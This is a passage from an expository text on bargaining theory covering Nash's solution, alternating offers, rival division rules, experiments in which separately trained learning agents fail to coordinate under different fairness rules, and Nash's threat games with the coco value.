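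The feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. We can enclose it in a square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂. If the players could choose any point in the square, the solution would lie on the diagonal by symmetry and on the line by efficiency, so it would be (1, 1). The original feasible set also contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives this point is still the solution when the players can choose only from that set. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into N.

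When the possible gains form a triangle with a straight frontier, as in the division of 100, rescaling makes the set symmetric, so the proof does not need the last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The proof uses that axiom when the frontier bends.

### The demand game

The axioms do not explain why self-interested players would reach this agreement. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived the same solution from a non-cooperative game in which both players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get their fallback payoffs.

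In the division of 100, suppose Row demands 30 and Column demands 70. Neither gains by changing their demand alone, because demanding more would prevent agreement and demanding less would bring them less. The same is true of every pair of demands that adds up to 100 and gives each player at least their fallback, so the demand game by itself does not narrow the choice among efficient agreements. The game also has equilibria without agreement, for example when both players demand 100.

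Nash narrowed it by supposing that the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Both players assign the same probability, p(t), to demands totalling t being compatible. This probability is 1 for totals up to 100 and falls smoothly towards 0 beyond that. A player who asks for slightly more gets more if the demands are still compatible, but runs a greater risk of losing the whole gain from agreement. When the demands are close to 30 and 70, Column has a gain of about 30 to lose and Row only about 10. Any risk high enough to stop Row from asking for more would therefore make Column ask for less.

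Row chooses a demand to maximise g₁p(t), where g₁ is Row's gain over the fallback and p(t) is the probability that demands totalling t are compatible. At the best demand, p + g₁p′ = 0, where p′ is the slope of p. Column's best demand satisfies the same equation with g₂ in place of g₁, so the two gains must be equal. If p(t) = exp(−(t − 100)²) for totals above 100, the players demand about 40.01 and 60.01, and the probability that their demands are compatible is 99.94 per cent. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach 40 and 60. When the frontier is curved, the same reasoning leads to the point with the largest product of gains.

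The result depends on how the probability falls as the players ask for more. If they thought any amount between 100 and 102 was equally likely, the risk from asking for more would jump as soon as the total passed 100. Every split of 100 that gave each player a gain of at least 2 would then be an equilibrium. Van Damme allowed for such cases with a precise result, which Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi restate in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026). Nash's solution is the only equilibrium of the demand game that has another equilibrium close to it under every small, continuous uncertainty of this kind.

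An early textbook by Luce and Raiffa called Nash's argument ingenious but added that "we fail to see why it is relevant" (quoted in Duman and Trockel, 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*). Duman and Trockel object that the usual perturbations build in the equal division of gains. They prove that a similar family of perturbations can single out any unequal division instead, but in their perturbed games the two players face different probabilities for the same pair of demands. For example, if Row's probability is always the cube of Column's, Row is the more cautious player and the split of 100 approaches 30 for Row and 70 for Column. Nash's result therefore depends on the players sharing one view of the risk, which is itself a kind of symmetry.

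Harsanyi supported the same solution with a principle about concessions that he took from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Suppose Row demands 50 and Column demands 65, so one must give way. Giving way would reduce Row's gain from 30 to 15, a loss of half, and Column's from 25 to 10, a loss of 60 per cent. Column would therefore accept a larger risk of breakdown to avoid conceding, so under Zeuthen's principle Row gives way. The proposal with the larger product of gains always wins such a contest (here Column's, with 375 against 300). But the principle is an extra assumption beyond the usual idea of rational play, under which either player giving way would be an equilibrium.

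### Alternating offers

The demand game gives the players only one chance to agree. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model sets no limit on the number of rounds. Row proposes a division of a surplus of 1, and Column accepts or refuses. If Column refuses, Column proposes in the next round, and they keep alternating until one accepts. Both players discount payoffs by a factor of δ per round. Neither can commit to a position, and the solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

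Suppose that whoever proposes can expect a share x. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δx now. The proposer will offer exactly that much and keep the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives

x = 1/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9 the first proposer gets 0.526 and the other player gets 0.474, and they agree immediately. At δ = 0.5 the first proposer gets two thirds. If the players can exchange offers quickly, δ is close to 1, so the advantage of going first nearly disappears and each gets about half.

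This calculation assumed that every proposer can expect the same share. Binmore and colleagues give a proof by the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton that doesn't need this assumption. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least. A responder accepts any offer above δM, since refusing is worth at most δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Subtracting the first inequality from the second shows that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal, so 1/(1 + δ) is the only share a proposer can get in equilibrium.

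A variant of the model connects it to Nash's solution for any convex feasible set. Instead of losing value through delay, the players run a risk of 1 − δ after each refusal that the talks will collapse and leave them with their fallback payoffs. Let Row propose gains of A₁ for Row and A₂ for Column, and let Column propose gains of B₁ and B₂. Each proposal leaves the other player just willing to accept, so A₂ = δB₂ and B₁ = δA₁. It follows that

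A₁A₂ = A₁ × δB₂ = B₁B₂.

The two proposals are different points with the same product of gains, so on the frontier of a convex set they lie on opposite sides of the point with the largest product. As the risk of collapse goes to zero, the proposals approach each other, so both converge to that point.

In the example of the player with square-root utility, if the risk of collapse is 10 per cent, Row proposes to take 36.9 of the 100 and Column proposes to give Row 29.9. At 1 per cent the figures are 33.7 and 33.0, close to Nash's 33⅓. In this model, risk aversion reduces a player's share because a player who dislikes gambling on another round will accept a smaller offer.

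### Choosing the right fallback

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that impatience and the risk of breakdown both lead to Nash's solution, but only if the modeller chooses utilities and a fallback point that match the players' reason for settling. This choice affects how the players divide 100. If talks may collapse by accident and leave Row with 20 and Column with 40, the players agree on about 40 for Row and 60 for Column.

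Now suppose that 20 and 40 are offers from other people, which either player can leave the negotiation to accept. The players settle only because they are impatient, and they get nothing while they talk. If they can make offers in quick succession, Row and Column split the money about equally, because neither would give up 50 to take 20 or 40. In this version of the model, an outside offer affects the bargain only when it is better than what the player who has it would get without it. If Column could get 60 elsewhere, Row would get 40 and Column 60. In a wage dispute, the relevant fallback may be what each side earns during a strike rather than what it could earn by ending the relationship.

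Differences in patience also change the result. If Row discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and Column at 10 per cent, Row gets two thirds of the surplus when offers follow each other quickly. This split matches an asymmetric version of Nash's solution that raises each player's gain to a power before multiplying. If each round of delay instead costs the players a fixed sum, the player with the lower cost takes the entire surplus when making the first offer, however small the difference in costs.

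Two such different games lead to Nash's solution, which is some evidence for it. In the demand game, players commit completely to their demands, while in Rubinstein's model they cannot commit at all. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that people can often make real commitments like those in the demand game, and Binmore and colleagues took the same view in their 1989 survey. Rubinstein's model needs a fixed order of offers and exactly two players. Shaked showed that when three players take turns proposing and δ is at least 1/2, every division of the surplus can be an equilibrium.

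Both models also assume that the players know each other's preferences. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) notes that Rubinstein's players agree at once, whereas many real bargainers agree only after a costly delay, and that private information is a leading explanation for such delays.

### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Critics of Nash's fourth axiom argue that an option can affect what is fair even if nobody chooses it. In an example from Nalebuff, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli and get nothing if they disagree. Bea would like all of it, but Abe is full after two thirds. If Abe had wanted it all, the problem would have been symmetric and each would have got half. His smaller appetite only removes the extra benefit he would get from more than two thirds, so under Nash's rule each still gets half. Abe then has 75 per cent of what he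 wanted, and Bea has 50 per cent.

Nalebuff points out that Abe and Bea could instead measure what each gives up compared with their ideal outcome. Applying the same four axioms to these sacrifices gives Abe a third of the serving and Bea two thirds, so each gives up a third of a serving. The two approaches agree when the frontier is a straight line, but they differ here because it has a kink, and each person will prefer the approach that favours them. The experiments Nalebuff cites had mixed results. In one from 1974 the participants came closer to equal sacrifices, while in a game from 1979 eight of nine negotiations ended at or near equal gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution from different axioms.

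The usual reply is that Nash's axiom is about how people negotiate rather than what is fair. In the alternating-offers model, both players' proposals are close to the final agreement when δ is close to 1. At δ = 0.9, Abe would ask for 0.526 of the broccoli, and Bea would offer him 0.474. Both shares are below two thirds, so it makes no difference whether Abe would enjoy more than that. His appetite matters only when δ is below 1/2, because a proposer with unlimited appetite would then get more than two thirds.

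This is a good reply if the aim is to predict what two bargainers will do. Binmore and colleagues explicitly set aside the questions of what agreement is just and how an arbiter should settle a dispute. But other people use Nash's solution as a standard of fairness. For example, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, build a system that proposes divisions to negotiators, and they measure how equitable its proposals are by how close they are to Nash's solution. That use requires a reason why a fair arbiter should ignore Abe's appetite. Nash's argument about promising to give up other options does not provide one, because it assumes that those options had no part in making the original agreement fair, which the critics deny.

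### When the feasible set is not convex

Players cannot always agree to a lottery, perhaps because the loser would not honour the result, and without lotteries the feasible set may not be convex. If the two concert-goers cannot toss a coin, their only options are Bach at (3, 2), Stravinsky at (2, 3) and the fallback at (0, 0). Both concerts have a product of 6, so maximising the product does not settle which one to attend. The axioms also cannot all be satisfied, because the only outcome that treats the friends equally is the fallback, which is inefficient. A coin toss would give each friend an expected payoff of 2.5 and raise the product to 6.25.

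Without lotteries, the choice can also be very sensitive to small changes in payoffs. Stravinsky has the larger product when Row's payoff from Bach is 2.9, but Bach does when it is 3.1, so Column's payoff falls from 3 to 2. With lotteries, the same change only raises the probability of Bach from 0.39 to 0.59.

If the feasible set is not convex, Nash's uniqueness proof can fail even when a single point has the largest product. Suppose the feasible points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0.3). The product is largest at (1, 1), but the payoffs at (3, 0.3) add up to more than 2, so that point lies outside the square used in the proof. This could not happen in a convex set, because the players could also reach the points between (1, 1) and (3, 0.3), and some of those have a product greater than 1.

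Alternating offers don't resolve the friends' disagreement either. Suppose each refusal ends the talks with probability 0.1. If both friends expect to end up at Bach, Row refuses Stravinsky, because Row would get 2 by accepting but expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from waiting. Column then does best to accept Bach. By the same reasoning, there is another equilibrium in which both expect Stravinsky and Row gives way.

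Money that comes only in whole cents causes a similar problem. If two players divide a dollar and δ is above 0.99, a player loses less than a cent by waiting a round. A player can then credibly refuse an offer one cent short of what they expected, so any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this seldom matters in practice, because they expect people to draw finer distinctions between sums of money than between degrees of patience.

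## Rival rules for dividing the gains, and agents that follow different ones

Maximizing Nash's product of gains is one of several rules economists have proposed for choosing a point on the frontier. Each of its main rivals breaks at least one of his axioms, and some have an attractive property that his rule lacks. The choice of rule matters for software agents because those that follow different rules may fail to agree.

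### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

Under Nash's rule, a player can lose when the available agreements improve. Suppose Row and Column both get 0 if they fail to agree, and the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75), which has the largest product of payoffs. Now suppose new agreements move the corner at (0.75, 0.75) out to (1, 0.7). Whatever Row receives, Column can now receive at least as much as before. But the largest product is now at (1, 0.7), so Column's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

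The rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 avoids this. It selects the efficient agreement that gives each player the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, which is the most they could gain without pushing the other below the fallback. In both sets above, each player's greatest possible gain is 1, so the rule selects the efficient point with equal gains. This is (0.75, 0.75) in the first set and about (0.77, 0.77) in the second, so both players benefit from the new agreements.

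The axiom behind the rule is monotonicity, which requires that neither player end up worse off when the feasible set grows but each player's greatest possible gain stays the same. Only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and independence of units. To see why, we can put the fallback at (0, 0) and rescale the utilities so that each player's greatest possible gain is 1. Let (k, k) be the efficient point with equal gains. The smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must select (k, k) from it. The full set contains this smaller set and has the same greatest possible gains, so each player must get at least k there too. Since (k, k) is efficient, neither player can get more.

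The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Nalebuff's broccoli example, Nash's rule gives Abe and Bea half each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule takes account of Abe's smaller appetite and gives him two fifths and Bea three fifths, so each gets 60 per cent of what they wanted.

A player can still lose under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule if the greatest possible gains change. Suppose the feasible set is a square with its outer corner at (1, 1), which the rule selects. If the outcome worth (1, 0) becomes worth (2, 0), Row's greatest possible gain doubles. The rule now gives each player two thirds of their greatest possible gain, which is (1.33, 0.67), so Column's gain falls from 1 to 0.67. Stastny and colleagues therefore overstate the rule's merits when they say, in their comparison of the four rules, that it ensures nobody loses when the payoffs of any outcome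 rise.

### Rules that compare utilities

The egalitarian rule selects the largest equal gains that are feasible. When the feasible set grows, these gains can't shrink, so neither player loses. But which gains count as equal depends on the units of each player's utility. The rule can also select an inefficient outcome when one player reaches their maximum gain before the other. If Column can gain at most 1 but Row can gain up to 2 without reducing Column's gain, the rule selects (1, 1) even though (2, 1) is available. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by considering only efficient agreements and choosing the one that is best for whichever player gains less.

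The utilitarian rule, which they attribute to Harsanyi, selects the agreement with the largest total payoff. Its choice also depends on the units of utility. In this simple form, the rule ignores the fallback point, so it can select an agreement that one player would refuse.

| Rule | What it selects | Independent of units of utility | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Nobody loses when options improve |
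|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Largest product of gains | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | Equal fractions of the greatest possible gains | Yes | No | Only if the greatest possible gains stay the same |
| **Egalitarian** | Largest equal gains | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Utilitarian** | Largest total payoff | No | Yes | No |

Nash's is the only efficient and symmetric rule with "yes" in the first two columns, and it doesn't have "yes" in the third, so choosing such a rule means giving up at least one of the three properties. Experiments have not settled which rule people prefer, according to *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues.

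Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of these properties, and some theorists have tried to replace all or part of it. *Bargaining: Nash, Consensus, or Compromise?* (2023) splits the axiom into parts and replaces the controversial ones one at a time, which produces two new rules that depart gradually from Nash's. Under one of the replacements, if the fallback gets worse and more agreements become acceptable as a result, the chosen agreement stays the same unless one of the newly acceptable agreements is better for both players.

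Someone who rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives can still accept Nash's rule, because the rule can also be justified without that axiom. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a version for any number of players that instead uses a condition called multilateral stability. This condition requires that if some players take their agreed payoffs and leave, applying the rule again to the rest gives them the payoffs they had already agreed to.

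### One problem with four answers

Suppose Row and Column divide one unit of a good, and both get a utility of 0 if they fail to agree. If Row's share is x, Row's utility is 2x and Column's is √(1 − x), so Column is the risk-averse player.

Nash's rule maximises 2x√(1 − x), which is largest when x = 2/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, which is 2 for Row and 1 for Column, so x = √(1 − x) and x is about 0.618. The egalitarian rule requires 2x = √(1 − x), so x is about 0.390. The utilitarian rule maximises 2x + √(1 − x), which is largest when x = 15/16, leaving Column with a sixteenth of the good. At that point, moving a little more of the good to Row would lower Column's utility by as much as it raised Row's.

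| Rule | Row's share | Row's utility | Column's utility | Row's share if Row's utility is x instead of 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 0.667 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.667 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0.618 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.618 |
| **Egalitarian** | 0.390 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.618 |
| **Utilitarian** | 0.938 | 1.88 | 0.25 | 0.750 |

The last column repeats the calculation with Row's utilities halved, which changes none of Row's choices. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule give the same shares as before. The egalitarian rule gives Row more, because Row now needs more of the good to match Column's utility. The utilitarian rule gives Row less, because each bit of the good now adds less to total utility when Row gets it. If we multiplied Row's original utilities by ten instead, Row's share would fall to 0.049 under the egalitarian rule and rise to 0.999 under the utilitarian one.

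Most of the spread between 0.390 and 0.938 therefore comes from comparing the players' utilities. When each player's best outcome has a utility of 1, as in the last column, the egalitarian rule gives the same share as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and the shares range only from 0.618 to 0.750.

The remaining differences come from how the rules weigh one player's gain against the other's loss. At Nash's split, giving Row another hundredth of the good would raise Row's gain by 1.5 per cent and reduce Column's by about the same percentage, so the product of their gains stops rising. But as a fraction of each player's best outcome, Row would gain 0.010 and Column would lose only 0.0087. A rule that maximises the sum of these fractions would therefore shift the split further in Row's favour, to 0.750.

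### Adding utilities without comparing scales

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends relative utilitarianism, which scales each player's utility so that their fallback is 0 and their best outcome is 1, then maximises the sum. The result therefore doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's utility. Peitler considers the plain utilitarian rule suitable when utilities have an absolute meaning, such as how much each person would pay for an outcome.

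Peitler argues against the older rules using the example of an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible item to one of two people. Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the arbitrator must toss a coin. But an arbitrator who follows expected utility theory values the toss at the average of the two possible results, and so cannot strictly prefer it to both. Under relative utilitarianism, the two allocations and every lottery between them are equally good.

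Many people would still want the coin toss. Peitler replies that they may want it for reasons other than the fairness of the lottery itself. People may like to see that they are being treated equally, a coin is a natural way to break a tie, and tossing one stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which states that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak support, because in most legal disputes one side has the better case, whereas the two people who want the item have equal claims.

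The objection is also less troubling for two people who bargain directly. There is no arbitrator whose preferences have to be consistent, and each person only needs to prefer the coin toss to having no agreement. Relative utilitarianism also fails to settle some of the simplest problems. When two players with linear utility divide 100 units of money, with fallbacks of 20 and 40, every acceptable split gives the same sum, so the rule does not choose between them. Peitler allows for a separate tie-breaking principle in such cases, but that principle alone would then determine the split.

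### A selfish reason to maximise the total

The utilitarian rule can suit a selfish negotiator, even though it looks like a rule for altruists. In *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* (2023), Dave de Jonge considers automated negotiators that choose from a finite list of agreements. He treats the choice of how far to concede as a game and selects one of its equilibria. He concludes that a purely self-interested agent should usually aim for the agreement with the largest sum of utilities, rather than the largest product.

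The conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent will be on each side of the negotiation equally often. Suppose a company uses the same program half the time as a buyer and half the time as a seller. The program can aim for an agreement worth 7 to the buyer and 2 to the seller, or for one worth 4 to each. The second agreement has the larger product (16 against 14), but the first has the larger sum (9 against 8), so a program that always aims for the first earns the company an average of 4.5, compared with 4 from the second.

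Adding the utilities is legitimate here because both numbers are payoffs to the same company in different roles, so nobody has to compare the welfare of two people. But a company that only ever sells has no reason to accept 2 when it could get 4. Even a company that plays both roles needs its partners to aim for the same agreement when they are the sellers. Otherwise it will give way as a seller without being compensated as a buyer.

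### A game that divides the rules

In a 2021 paper on normative disagreement, Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when learning agents follow different rules. Their simplest test is an asymmetric version of the concert game.

| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are efficient equilibria. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, which has a total payoff of 5 against 4 for Stravinsky, while the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss between the two, which has expected payoffs of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects the coin toss, because it gives each player three quarters of their greatest possible gain. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for when the owners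 of separately trained agents build in rules that conflict in this way.

They accept that some efficient outcomes have no reasonable rule behind them. If the two concerts paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second would be efficient, but it would have a smaller total payoff, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. They argue that no impartial rule would recommend it, so agreeing to be impartial at least reduces the number of outcomes in dispute.

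The asymmetry in their main example depends on comparing the players' utilities. If we halve Row's payoffs, the two concerts give (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the game becomes symmetric. Any efficient and symmetric rule that doesn't depend on the units of utility must then recommend the coin toss. Two owners who both refused to compare utilities would therefore agree in this game, although they could still disagree in others, such as the division problem above. A developer who trains an agent with numerical rewards may compare utilities without noticing, by adding the two agents' rewards.

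### What happened when the agents met

Stastny and colleagues compared agents trained together with agents from separate training runs. The agents played the asymmetric concert game repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.96 per round. The researchers trained them using two learning methods already known to produce cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the first method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), each learner considers how its own changes will affect what the other learns, without being told which outcome is fair. The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), requires the developer to choose a measure of the players' joint welfare. It trains a cooperative strategy that maximises this measure and a punishment strategy that it switches to when the other agent appears to defect. Some of the amTFT agents maximised the total payoff. Others maximised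 the total minus a penalty for inequality, which in this game led them to Stravinsky.

The working draft gives the average payoffs per round. The LOLA figures and the amTFT figures each come from 40 training runs.

| Agents | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA, trained together** | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| **LOLA, trained separately** | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| **amTFT, trained separately, both utilitarian** | 3.87 | 0.97 |
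| **amTFT, trained separately, both inequality-averse** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **amTFT, trained separately, with different rules** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA agents' strategies depended only on what both players had done in the previous round. Agents that learned together nearly always reached an efficient outcome, but which one varied from run to run. Some pairs always went to Bach, some always went to Stravinsky, and some alternated. When Stastny and colleagues matched agents from different runs, the total payoff fell by about half. Separately trained LOLA agents still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate.

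The amTFT agents did well with separately trained partners when both followed the same rule. With different rules, one always went to Bach and the other to Stravinsky, so they never met. This happened regardless of which player had which rule. If Row's agent is inequality-averse and Column's is utilitarian, each goes to the concert the other player prefers and both still get nothing, so the failure does not require either owner to be selfish.

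The zeros in the table are unsurprising because the experimenters gave the agents incompatible aims and no way to reconcile them. The LOLA result is more informative because those agents developed incompatible habits without anyone asking them to. Agents can make incompatible choices even when their interests are identical. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating a shared-payoff game as a single decision problem preserves the best achievable payoff but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will choose. Independent learners may pick different ones, a problem that a central planner can avoid by picking one for all of them.

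Stastny and colleagues also tested a more complicated game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. To collect a "cooperation coin", both agents must step on it at the same time, and it benefits one more than the other. Each agent can also collect a "disagreement coin" of its own colour by itself. Collecting only cooperation coins produces the largest total payoff. Under a rule that also takes equality into account, the less favoured agent can sometimes take a disagreement coin.

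Stastny and colleagues found that the amTFT agents in this game classified some actions as defection and punished them, even though the other agent was following a different but impartial rule of fairness. In the concert game, the agents did not treat the other's choice as defection, but they had no way to respond to it, so they kept failing to coordinate.

These were very simple agents, each trained from scratch for a single game. Some were small neural networks, while the LOLA agents in the concert game were short tables of probabilities for each possible outcome of the previous round. Their developers had also selected the settings that worked best when agents played with their training partners. The experiments show that methods that succeed in social dilemmas can fail in bargaining problems, but they don't indicate how often present-day AI systems would fail.

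### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues' remedy was to give each agent a set of acceptable rules. The agent starts with one, and if it notices that its partner is following a different acceptable rule, it picks again at random from its set. It punishes its partner only if no acceptable rule explains the partner's behavior. Two such agents can keep switching until they happen to follow the same rule. In the concert game, they failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

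The coin game results were more mixed. In the table below, a score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two rules, and 0 means they did no better than if cooperation had failed completely.

| | Other agent: utilitarian only | Other agent: inequality-averse only | Other agent: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent: utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **One agent: inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
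| **One agent: accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two players followed different rules, cooperation collapsed in only one of the two possible assignments, with a score of 0.12. With the rules swapped, the pair scored 0.92. Cooperation probably collapsed because the less favoured agent was inequality-averse, so it took an extra coin to even things out and its utilitarian partner punished it. A utilitarian agent in the less favoured position would not take extra coins, so its partner would have nothing to punish. In the case that collapsed, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

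### Why flexibility can be exploited

A flexible agent avoids conflict with a stubborn one by giving the stubborn one what it wants. The working draft illustrates this with a protocol for the concert game. Both agents first announce the rules they are willing to follow. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a rule at random from the overlap. If not, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Row does best under the utilitarian rule and Column under the inequality-averse one, so each agent can either insist on the rule that favours it or accept both.

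| | Column insists | Column accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both accept both rules, they get (3, 1.5) on average, the same as from the coin toss. But this is not an equilibrium, because Row could get 4 by insisting on its preferred rule, and Column could get 2 by insisting on its own. In each pure equilibrium, one side insists and the other gives way. The players disagree about which side should give way, so the original bargaining problem recurs as a dispute over which rules to announce. In the mixed equilibrium, each side insists with probability 1/3. They then fail to agree a ninth of the time, and the expected payoffs are 2.67 for Row and 1.33 for Column.

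Stastny and colleagues point out that if the players had identical interests and only needed to choose the same action, announcing that you will accept either action could never leave you worse off.

Better-designed agents cannot fully avoid the problem. Suppose that a pair of utilitarian agents and a pair of egalitarian agents are both equilibria of the repeated concert game. If Row's agent is utilitarian and Column's is egalitarian, Row can get at most 2 a round. If Row could get more, it would gain by replacing its own agent in the egalitarian pair with a utilitarian one, so that pair would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning about the utilitarian pair, Column can get at most 1. The agents can therefore get at most (2, 1), which is two thirds of what each would get from the coin toss.

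Agents that settled on the coin toss when they disagreed would exceed this limit, but Row would then have a reason to start a disagreement with an egalitarian partner. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness, where robustness means cooperating with partners that follow other rules. They state the limit for either way of assigning the rules to the players, but the argument works only when each agent follows the rule that favours its own side.

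The limit is a best case. If both agents permanently punish any departure from their own rule, as in grim trigger, each treats the other's first move as a violation. From then on, each can hold the other to a payoff no higher than the lowest an opponent could force on it.

The most direct solution is for the owners to agree on a rule before they train their agents. Stastny and colleagues think this would be easy in a game as small as this one, but that full agreement would probably be intractable for complex systems, so they suggest looking for ways to get most of the benefit from limited communication. Choosing at random between two rules, as in the protocol, can be inefficient when the frontier is curved. In the division problem above, a coin toss between Nash's split and the utilitarian one gives Row an expected utility of 1.60 and Column 0.41. Giving Row 0.802 of the good for certain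 would give Row the same utility and Column 0.44. The agents may also disagree about how likely each rule should be, which is another bargaining problem.

Stastny and colleagues also propose training agents to deliberate together about which axioms a fair rule should satisfy. Agents could then settle disputes their developers had not anticipated, but an agent could still argue only for the axioms that favour its owner. In the experiments, each agent at least knew the other's payoffs, so neither could gain by misrepresenting how much it would lose under a rule.

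## Threats and the fallback point

The bargaining rules described so far take the fallback point as given, but players can often change it. In the earlier division of 100 units of money, if Row improves its own fallback, perhaps by finding another partner, Row's share under Nash's rule rises by half the improvement. Row can gain just as much by lowering Column's fallback by the same amount, for example by finding a way to harm Column if the talks fail. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules also depend on the fallback point, so they too reward a player who can make the other's fallback worse.

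### Committing to threats before bargaining

Nash modelled this in 1953, in the published version of the paper that introduced the demand game. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes his model and its successors. In Nash's model, each player first chooses a threat, a strategy they commit to using if there is no agreement. They then bargain, with the payoffs from carrying out both threats (f₁ for Row and f₂ for Column) as the fallback point.

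Suppose the players can pay each other in money, and let M be the largest total payoff they can achieve. In the second stage, they split the surplus equally, so Row gets M/2 + (f₁ − f₂)/2 and Column gets M/2 − (f₁ − f₂)/2. In the first stage, Row therefore wants to maximize f₁ − f₂ and Column wants to minimize it, which makes choosing threats a zero-sum game even if the original game is not. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the amount one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding, so the threats lead to a single division of the money. If the players cannot pay each other, the second stage still ends on the Pareto frontier, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so their interests in choosing threats remain opposed.

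In equilibrium, neither player carries out a threat, because both know what they would get if they failed to agree, and some efficient agreement gives each of them at least that much. The threats still determine how much each player gets. The model also needs a way to bind players to their threats, because carrying one out may hurt the player who made it. Without one, the other player could refuse to concede and expect the threat to be dropped.

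### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai give a formula for the result when utility is transferable. They split each pair of payoffs into a cooperative part, in which both players get the average (u₁ + u₂)/2, and a competitive part, in which Row gets (u₁ − u₂)/2 and Column gets the negative of that. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is

Row: M/2 + V, Column: M/2 − V,

where V is the value to Row of the zero-sum game made up of the competitive parts. The players choose the actions with the largest total and then use a payment to reach these amounts.

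Suppose that only Row has a choice of action, and Column can do nothing except pay.

| Row's action | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Total | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 1 | −5 | −4 | 3 |

The largest total is 8 and V is 3, so the coco value is (7, 1). To reach it, Row works and Column pays Row 3. Nash's model gives the same answer. Row threatens to attack, which makes the fallback (1, −5). Agreement then raises the total from −4 to 8, and each player gets half of the gain, or 6. If the fallback were (4, 4), each player would keep 4 with no payment.

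Attacking would lower Row's payoff by 3 and Column's by 9. In a game like this one, a threat that would lower the payoff of the player making it by c and the victim's by d shifts (d − c)/2 from the victim to the player making the threat. A more destructive weapon is therefore more profitable, even though nobody uses it. If the attack left Column with −1,005 instead of −5, Column would have to transfer 503 to Row instead of 3.

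The coco value does not always depend on such extortion. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, two hot-dog sellers, Row and Column, each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they want 100. Row earns $1 per hot dog and Column earns $2. If both sellers choose the same place, they split its customers.

| | Column: airport | Column: beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
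| **Row: beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The sellers' total payoff is largest, at 240, when Row goes to the airport and Column goes to the beach. In the competitive game, both go to the beach and V is −25, so the coco value is (95, 145). Column pays Row $55 to stay away from the beach. Row's threat is to compete there, which Row would do anyway without an agreement because the beach is the better choice for each seller whatever the other does.

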